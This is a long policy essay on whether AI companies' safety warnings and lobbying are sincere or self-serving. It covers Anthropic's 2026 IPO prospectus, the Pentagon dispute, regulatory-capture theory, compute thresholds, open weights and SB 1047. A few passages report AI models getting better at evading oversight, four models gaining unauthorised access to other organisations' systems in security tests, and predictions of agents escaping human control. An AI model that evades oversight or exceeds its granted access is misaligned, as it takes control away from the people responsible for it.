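A bank that lets an AI model work on its accounts needs to know that the model won't leak data, invent figures or do something nobody asked for. It cannot check most of this itself, so it relies partly on the seller's reputation. Ortutay (2026) observed in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how much it cares about safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead over OpenAI in June largely to its early focus on these customers.

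But the bank mostly wants reliability, and has no special interest in whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen. Talk of catastrophe helps sell the model only if the bank assumes that a company worried about extinction also checks for smaller faults. That is a reasonable guess, but a company could assign its best people to preventing biological attacks and still sell a chatbot that makes mistakes on invoices.

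Customers also dislike some safeguards, particularly those that block legitimate work. In early September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that the two companies had swapped their usual roles. Anthropic was trying to loosen some of the safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI was limiting the release of its new model, Astra, and its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, predicted that AI agents would escape human control and pay for their own computing power. Evidently, a company with a reputation for caution may still relax its safeguards when customers complain.

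Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a company losing business over a safety position. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors that, however the case ends, customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

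*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic is not a hypocrite, because it paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions that spring. The refusal may have won Anthropic some customers and recruits who dislike surveillance. But it also led the president to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's product, which no company would choose as a marketing strategy.

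### Voters

Voters elect the people who write AI laws and approve data centres, so their opinion matters to the companies even if they never pay for a model. In polls, voters have favoured caution since the first appeals. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter rules. It found that 72 percent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 percent preferred to speed it up.

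In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Because the question combined AI safety with data security, the result does not show how many people chose the rules out of concern about catastrophic risk.

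A chief executive who asks for regulation therefore takes the more popular position, but this may not make the company popular. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 58 percent were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far. But 59 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Public appearances by chief executives with political leaders may therefore reassure fewer people than either group hopes.

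These surveys all predate the escapes and break-ins of 2026, which are unlikely to have made people less cautious. They are also little guide to how strongly people feel, because agreeing with a pollster takes less effort than protesting. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that people across the United States demonstrated against data centres in July 2026. Much of the opposition to data centres is about electricity, water and land, and doesn't depend on beliefs about superintelligence. But when the head of an AI company says that AI might kill everyone, he gives these opponents another reason to object.

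### Investors

Anthropic filed confidentially for its initial public offering (IPO) on 1 June 2026. Three days later it called for the world to keep open the option of pausing AI development. Its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, became public on 26 October. By Ortutay's count, 93 of its 335 pages covered risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public.

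Anthropic told investors that the risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models were getting better at evading oversight, that four of them had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

This candour is partly explained by American law, which lets investors sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, so leaving that danger out would have been reckless. The length of the list of risks is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company said much less about risks to everyone else, and proposed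 a second prospectus for the public.

Warning investors about extinction also hurts a company's standing with them less than it might seem. Suppose an investor puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent. A share that would otherwise be worth $100 is then worth $80 on average, but so is a government bond that would otherwise be worth $100, and every other asset loses the same proportion of its value. The risk of extinction therefore gives the investor no reason to prefer the bond. A law that delayed Anthropic's next model by three months would lower the value of Anthropic's shares but not of the bond, so an investor should worry more about a slowdown than about extinction.

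Anthropic seems to have written its prospectus with such investors in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down its own willingness to pay for safety, and treats a slower pace as something for the whole industry. He reads the business plan as centered on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Five weeks after the prospectus appeared, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on the same activity. The two positions are consistent if the limit binds everyone, though each audience heard the position that suited it.

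Anthropic also listed "sweeping regulatory responses" among the risks to its business, and said that another company's accident could trigger them. Anthropic could fear such regulation and still want a law, since one that Amodei helps to draft would probably suit the company better than one that Congress passes in a panic.

Being a listed company will make caution harder to defend. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it had made the right call. OpenAI was at an earlier stage of its own IPO plans when Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. The Financial Times had reported in August that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and critics could easily connect that decision with those plans. The Next Web's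 *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders of its work on cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety.

AI shares were already falling when Anthropic listed. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November, which Reuters attributed to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and slower construction of data centres. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, as Nolan reported. The worries Reuters described are ordinary financial ones and are no sign that four years of warnings about extinction had frightened investors away, although people who believed the warnings may never have bought the shares.

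### The charge that fear is marketing

Critics argue that the warnings are advertisements, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and a customer who believes this will want it before a competitor has it. They also argue that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on current harms such as a chatbot's everyday errors. Criminals have misused Claude for fraud and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government. Khlaaf also describes the company's safety work as a "veneer" that it used to market itself.

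Some of the warnings also serve as advertisements. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws in widely used software that everyone had missed for nearly twenty years. Anthropic presented this as a danger, but any company that sells security software would have been glad to make the same announcement. But the flaws were real, so the announcement was useful to the public whatever Anthropic hoped to gain. Axios reported that it also prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, including Anthropic, a role no administration had played before.

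The warnings have created many opponents, which is evidence against the view that they are a sales campaign. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Mowshowitz describes as the core of the company's business plan. A company that only wanted to seem powerful could boast about medical discoveries or mathematics without giving anyone a reason to ban its product.

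If warnings about AI's dangers attract investors, Anthropic should have emphasized them in its prospectus, which addressed the people whose money it most wanted. Mowshowitz found that the company instead tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Ortutay, by contrast, wrote that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Mowshowitz's reading seems closer to the text, but lawyers edit a prospectus heavily, and by October every investor had already heard the warnings.

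Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, considers Anthropic sincere because its founders came from a community that feared AI and had worried about the release of ChatGPT. It concedes that large companies often ask for rules that keep out new ones, and that Facebook once asked for regulation to shift the blame for its own failings. As with the warnings from before 2023, a sincere fear can also be useful to the company that expresses it.

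Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. However, the experiments measured what people thought just after reading a headline, not how legislators divide their time. Even if the critics are wrong about the public, they may be right that talk of catastrophe distracts Congress, because a committee that spends its limited hours on superintelligence has fewer left for fraud.

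### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the same nonprofit's one-sentence statement on extinction. The new statement says Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

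The signatories included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 call for a pause, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models that compete with Claude.

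The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the first accusation, and Anthropic did drop the promise in February. The dispute over lobbying depends on the history of particular bills.

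Most of this could apply to other companies too. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. A company that had never claimed to be safer than its rivals would have given them less to attack.

An Anthropic spokesperson, responding to the wider criticism in Nolan's article, said the company had tried to show that it is possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. This statement does not answer any of the three accusations. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, which does address the second.

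The statement does not seem to have bothered investors, since Anthropic's value rose the day after it appeared. It may do more harm to recruitment. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Several signatories also teach or lead research on AI safety at universities such as MIT and Berkeley, where Anthropic would hope to recruit.

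## Safety rules that cost competitors more

The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. David Sacks makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wants strict rules because they would hurt its competitors. Economists have studied this kind of behaviour for more than fifty years, and their work gives some reason to be wary of any industry that asks for regulation.

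### Why economists are suspicious

The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules mainly serve the industry. He argued that existing companies benefit more from rules that keep newcomers out than from cash, because new companies would enter the industry and claim a share of the cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

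A rule can also hold back a substitute. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds. Concern for the roads cannot explain the difference, because a heavy truck does the same damage whether or not it competes with a train. But Stigler compared the weight limits for four-wheeled trucks across the 48 states and found that they were also looser where the roads were better, so the public's interest and the railways' interest had both shaped the rules.

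People now associate Stigler's article with regulatory capture, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler's former student Sam Peltzman thinks Stigler overstated his case. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) explains Peltzman's finding that industries often resist a new regulator and gain influence over it only once it exists. The AI companies are unusual in asking for the regulator too, either because they expect to benefit from it or because they fear something worse than regulation.

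Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. A company that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money immediately and may never recover it. If the company raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor must charge more or sell less, and the company can raise its own prices or win customers. It profits if this gain exceeds its own extra costs, even if the competitor stays in business.

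In the same year, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, published *Bootleggers and Baptists*. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law the bootleggers also wanted, without the two groups ever having to meet.

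The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he called chief executives who ask for regulation the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because one person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. The theory also leaves open whether the Baptists are right about alcohol.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $10 million a year in tests, audits and staff. That is 0.025 percent of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue and 20 percent for one with $50 million. The large company profits from the law if it can then raise its prices by more than 0.025 percent without losing sales.

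Rules can cost competitors more even if nobody intends it. Peltzman's examples include the American requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large drug companies can afford far more easily than small ones. He also cites the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, whose costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the company with $50 million would pay nothing, and one just above the threshold would pay 2 percent of its revenue. The law would no longer protect the largest companies from start-ups, but the exemption would create a smaller problem at the threshold. A company with $499 million in revenue that keeps half of each extra dollar as profit would have to add $20 million in revenue to recover the cost of crossing it. It might put off growing or sell itself to a larger company.

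Actual laws and proposals work much like this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often combine a high threshold for training compute with one for revenue or the cost of that compute. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold in its Advanced AI Framework but kept a size test. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require developers in both of its tiers to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest developers would also face assessments by licensed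 outside organisations.

The last column shows how much the hypothetical cost of $10 million a year would take from a company exactly at the threshold. The bill measures revenue and spending over three years, so its figures use the yearly average.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size of developer | Share taken by $10 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over $500 million in yearly revenue | 2% of revenue |
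| Anthropic's framework | over 10²⁵ FLOP | over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | 2% of revenue, or 1% of research spending |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | 60% of revenue, 3% of AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | 0.6% of revenue, 0.3% of AI spending |

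A company that has spent $1 billion on AI while earning $50 million depends on its investors' money, so its spending is a better guide than its revenue to what it can afford. The 60 percent of revenue is only 3 percent of that spending, which is a nuisance rather than a barrier. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) describes another House draft, from June, whose mandatory duties apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that he could hardly imagine a start-up reaching that figure. WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones could, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars to develop.

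The $10 million figure is an illustration, and the real cost depends on what the rules require. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a quality-management system for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. A company with €50 million in revenue would spend 0.14 percent of it each year on maintenance. Testing a frontier model for biological and cyber risks, or paying outside experts to work inside the company, would cost much more. Sacks's argument is therefore much stronger against mandatory testing of small developers than against a duty to publish a safety policy.

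### Sacks's charge and the replies to it

Sacks was already accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture when he was President Trump's AI czar. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, so he isn't a neutral judge either. In August 2026 he said Anthropic wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would have to wait in line for approval while China faced no such constraint (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

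The August dispute began when Gavin Baker, an investor, said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Outsiders cannot verify what Amodei said in private, so the terms of Anthropic's proposals are better evidence.

Sacks also tied his complaint about the fixed costs of Amodei's November plan to the number of models a company builds. VandeHei and Allen quoted his view that large labs can bear these costs, "especially when their product is a single model family". He contrasted such labs with businesses that build many small custom models for particular jobs. If assessing each model cost $1 million, a large lab with five models would pay $5 million, which it would barely notice. A company that earned $100 million and built 50 custom models for its clients would pay $50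 million, or half its revenue.

A size exemption spares that company, but it may not spare every business with a custom model. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used in a model's original training and in any later fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose. A large bank that adapted a powerful downloaded model might therefore count as a frontier developer if it also spent enough on AI. Congress could prevent this by counting only the compute that the bank itself adds.

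In a post on X in August, Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture by writing that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said SB 53 completely exempts companies below its threshold, and that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The SB 53 exemption is not quite complete, because a smaller developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must still publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious incidents. But Anthropic's objection to the SB 1047 threshold supports Amodei, because a company trying to burden small competitors would not ask the state to exempt more of them.

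Delays could also cost the frontier companies far more than paperwork would. Kahn cited a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, or $1.25 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10 percent and mandatory testing held it back for ten weeks, Anthropic would lose $1.25 billion in sales, or 125 times the $10 million in the example. Willison (2026) quoted Dean Ball's warning in June that every week of delay hurts because developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on sale. Anthropic would lose less if OpenAI and Google had to wait too, since its customers would have no better model to switch to. Smaller companies would still gain time to catch up if the delay applied only to the most capable models.

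Kahn himself replied to Sacks that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than Anthropic does under federal law, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but the public is better off with food safety laws than without them. The analogy is weaker on competition, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. That difference partly helps Amodei, since another $10 million to comply with safety rules will rarely stop a newcomer that must already spend $1 billion on research to compete.

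### Whether a smaller model is safe

Sacks accepts more regulation than his attacks suggest. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg interview, he called transparency and audit standards a good idea if the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies. In October he attacked a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written, but conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about which companies a law should cover.

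24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that the October draft set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. In late November, Sacks said this was about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A rough calculation supports his concern. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so reaching 10²⁵ would take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million, which many start-ups could pay.

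The company-size test therefore matters more than the compute threshold. Under Anthropic's June framework, a start-up that trained a model above the threshold would have no obligations until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Sacks's warning that the October draft would cover most of Silicon Valley is wrong for now if the draft has the same test, but right if it has no such test.

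The two sides also disagree about whether a law should keep applying only to the most advanced models as AI improves. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic leans toward covering other dangerous models too. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The company now suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

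Sacks is right that 10²⁵ is no longer the frontier, but a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on whether other models are more capable. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when a much smaller company might be able to train it, though better defences might reduce the harm.

Amodei's best answer to the accusation of regulatory capture is that his proposals exempt small companies, but the exemption leaves out some of the models that could become dangerous. Covering small developers would close that gap but strengthen Sacks's case. One solution would be to cover any dangerous model and charge developers a percentage of their revenue. At 0.025 percent, a company with $40 billion in revenue would pay $10 million and one with $50 million would pay $12,500. Anthropic's framework includes pooled funding for evaluators as an option, though mainly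 to keep them independent of the companies they assess.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe has chosen a similar approach and that its strict liability rules take effect on 9 December. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) also argues for general law, because laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies already selling it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules on how people use AI can burden developers too, because customers who face high compliance costs may not adopt the product.

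Liability works well for ordinary harms but poorly for catastrophes. A company with $50 million in assets that caused $10 billion in damage would go bankrupt after paying half a percent of it. Amodei doesn't treat liability as an alternative to regulation. Sacks accused the companies of bargaining for exemptions from antitrust law and liability in exchange for making their products safe. But Anthropic's June framework says that compliance should not give a company immunity or even a presumption in its favour. That counts against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company seeking protection would want immunity. Sacks's complaint about antitrust has more basis, because Amodei did ask for a waiver, though a narrow one.

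### Open-weight models

A start-up earning $50 million has little effect on what Anthropic can charge. OpenAI and Google have a much larger effect, but complying with safety rules would take as small a share of their revenue as of Anthropic's. If Anthropic wanted to raise its competitors' costs, it would gain more from rules on open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers without paying Anthropic.

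Some duties that look neutral are much harder for developers of open-weight models to meet. Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, make a developer restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic could do this with Claude by changing the settings on its own servers. An open-weight developer could take the model off its website, but thousands of people might already have copies, and the developer cannot monitor how they use them.

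This is not enough to show a bad motive, because the same facts make an open release more dangerous. If a carmaker could never recall a car, we would want it to test the brakes more thoroughly before selling one. Similarly, a fair rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities with its safeguards removed, and to publish the weights only if it passed. The FRONTIER Act takes a step in this direction by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its model, even a harmless one, would look much more like protection for companies that sell access through their own servers.

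Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks, and he supports testing them as they approach the frontier. This position is moderate, but it costs Anthropic nothing because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Someone who feared open-weight models and someone who only wanted fewer competitors could both support the same tests, so we can infer little about his motives from his support.

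In a July 2026 dispute, some critics wanted to treat Chinese open-weight models as the product of intellectual-property theft. Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast that this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI and that Anthropic didn't want the competition. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reported his examples of American companies that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the start-up Thinking Machines and the coding-tool maker Cursor. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in stopping theft, but a copied model is no more dangerous than an original one with the same abilities and safeguards, so a safety rule should treat the two alike. A rule that banned only the copied model would protect property, and its supporters should defend it on those grounds.

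### Chips for China

Chip export controls raise competitors' costs more directly than audits do, because they deny Chinese developers hardware they need. In June, Amodei credited the controls with much of America's lead in AI and said they should be "expanded, tightened". In January, he had argued that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips and that the United States had no reason to help it during what he considered the critical period (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

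Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, disagrees. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure, saying they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about 50 percent.

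Both companies' positions suit their business. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales and weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They may also leave more chips for American companies when supply is short. But Amodei would have reason to support the controls even if Anthropic gained nothing, because he thinks a longer lead over China would allow a longer slowdown.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Two months later, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but Amodei has kept arguing for export controls that hurt Nvidia's sales. We take this as evidence that he believes what he says about China. It is weaker evidence that he believes what he says about catastrophic risk, since someone could want to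 keep AI from an authoritarian government without fearing that AI will escape human control.

### Telling the two motives apart

A single rule rarely reveals a company's motive, because most safety rules help somebody's business, but a company's proposals are more informative when considered together. If it mainly wants to protect the public, it should propose rules that burden developers in proportion to the danger of their models and, where possible, to what they can afford, and it should accept rules that take away its own advantages. If it mainly wants to protect its market, we would expect it to propose high fixed costs for small competitors, immunity for companies that comply, and clauses like the Texas truck limit, which make sense only once we know who was competing with whom.

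Anthropic's proposals mostly fit the first description. They exempt small developers and leave the company open to lawsuits. Its change of mind about pace is harder to interpret. Parekh reports that in September Amodei floated a limit on the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but now prefers to hold back models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. Amodei says this approach rewards companies for making their models safer. That is a good reason, but a limit on computing power would probably have cost the richest companies, including Anthropic, the most. Karpf noted that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of more than $30 trillion as it prepared to list its shares, so it has a large financial interest to protect.

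Open-weight models could provide a better test of a company's motives. Suppose a competitor built one as useful as Claude, and independent evaluators found it safe even with its safeguards removed. Anthropic might lose a tenth of its customers to it. A company that opposed open-weight models only because of their dangers would have no reason to object to this one's release.

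## How the companies acted when specific laws were proposed

A company risks little by proposing a law that no legislature is considering. Once a real bill is introduced, the company has to say which clauses it will accept, and many of the companies' answers are on record in letters and official submissions. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI and Google opposed or tried to soften most of the bills they faced, while Anthropic tended to support milder versions. In 2026, OpenAI endorsed a stricter state law than its critics had expected.

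### The EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. On 24 May, the day he met Rishi Sunak, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. On 26 May, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorts AI systems by use and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring software. In 2022 EU lawmakers considered extending the high-risk label to general-purpose systems whose output could pass for human work. This would have covered GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time.

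OpenAI argued against the change in a white paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in June 2023, after Altman had spent weeks touring the world and calling for regulation. OpenAI said that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, but that customers could use it for high-risk purposes. Google and Microsoft had also urged the EU to put the strictest duties on businesses that apply a model to a risky task.

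That approach makes sense for a hiring tool, because the company selling the tool knows what it is for and OpenAI may not. It works badly for catastrophic risk. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer is in the best position to find and fix the problem before release, and there may be no business customer between the developer and the user to regulate.

The final EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, leaves general-purpose models out of the high-risk category and gives them their own rules. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI told TIME that it supported having a separate category.

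OpenAI's lobbying was more consistent with Altman's appeals than the headlines suggested. He had asked for licences for very capable models and warned against burdening weaker ones, and the amendment would have covered products that OpenAI was already selling. But his appeals also committed OpenAI to very little in 2023, because the strict rules he wanted were mainly for models that nobody had built.

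### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to turn them into specific steps in a code of practice, which was published in July 2025. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code agree to write a safety framework, test their models against it and report serious incidents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, still warned that the AI Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign and said the code went further than the Act.

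Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. If it fails, it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or up to $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue. We can therefore infer from the signatures that the three companies found the code an acceptable way to obey a law they already had to obey, but we can't infer whether they wanted the law.

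### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The final version would have required developers of the largest models, before training a model, to write a safety plan and make sure they could shut the model down. They would also have had to report incidents and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules and caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

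OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government because they concern national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any specific provision. He added that leaving California would not exempt a company, because the bill covered anyone who did business in the state. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that a bill was under consideration.

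Google also wrote to Wiener with objections. In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a planned state agency and most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. It wanted the law to let developers decide how to prevent catastrophes and hold them responsible if one occurred. The legislature accepted several of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic was not certain.

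Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, blames the veto partly on OpenAI's lobbyists. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that no single stakeholder determines the governor's decisions on AI.

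The Center for AI Safety's accusation that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills is true of SB 1047. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill, got much of what it wanted and still gave only lukewarm support. But it supported the bill more than OpenAI or Google did, and Amodei's letter may have made a veto slightly harder to defend.

Kwon's preference for federal rules deserves some sympathy, because a state has no intelligence agencies and few experts on biological weapons. But OpenAI was asking California to give up a binding law when the main federal safety bill it had endorsed that summer provided only for voluntary standards. The bill would have made the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, permanent in law and had it write those standards.

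### Anthropic's case for waiting

Amodei has since explained why Anthropic did not want detailed rules in 2023 and 2024. He writes that the company already thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape human control, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written too early could have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

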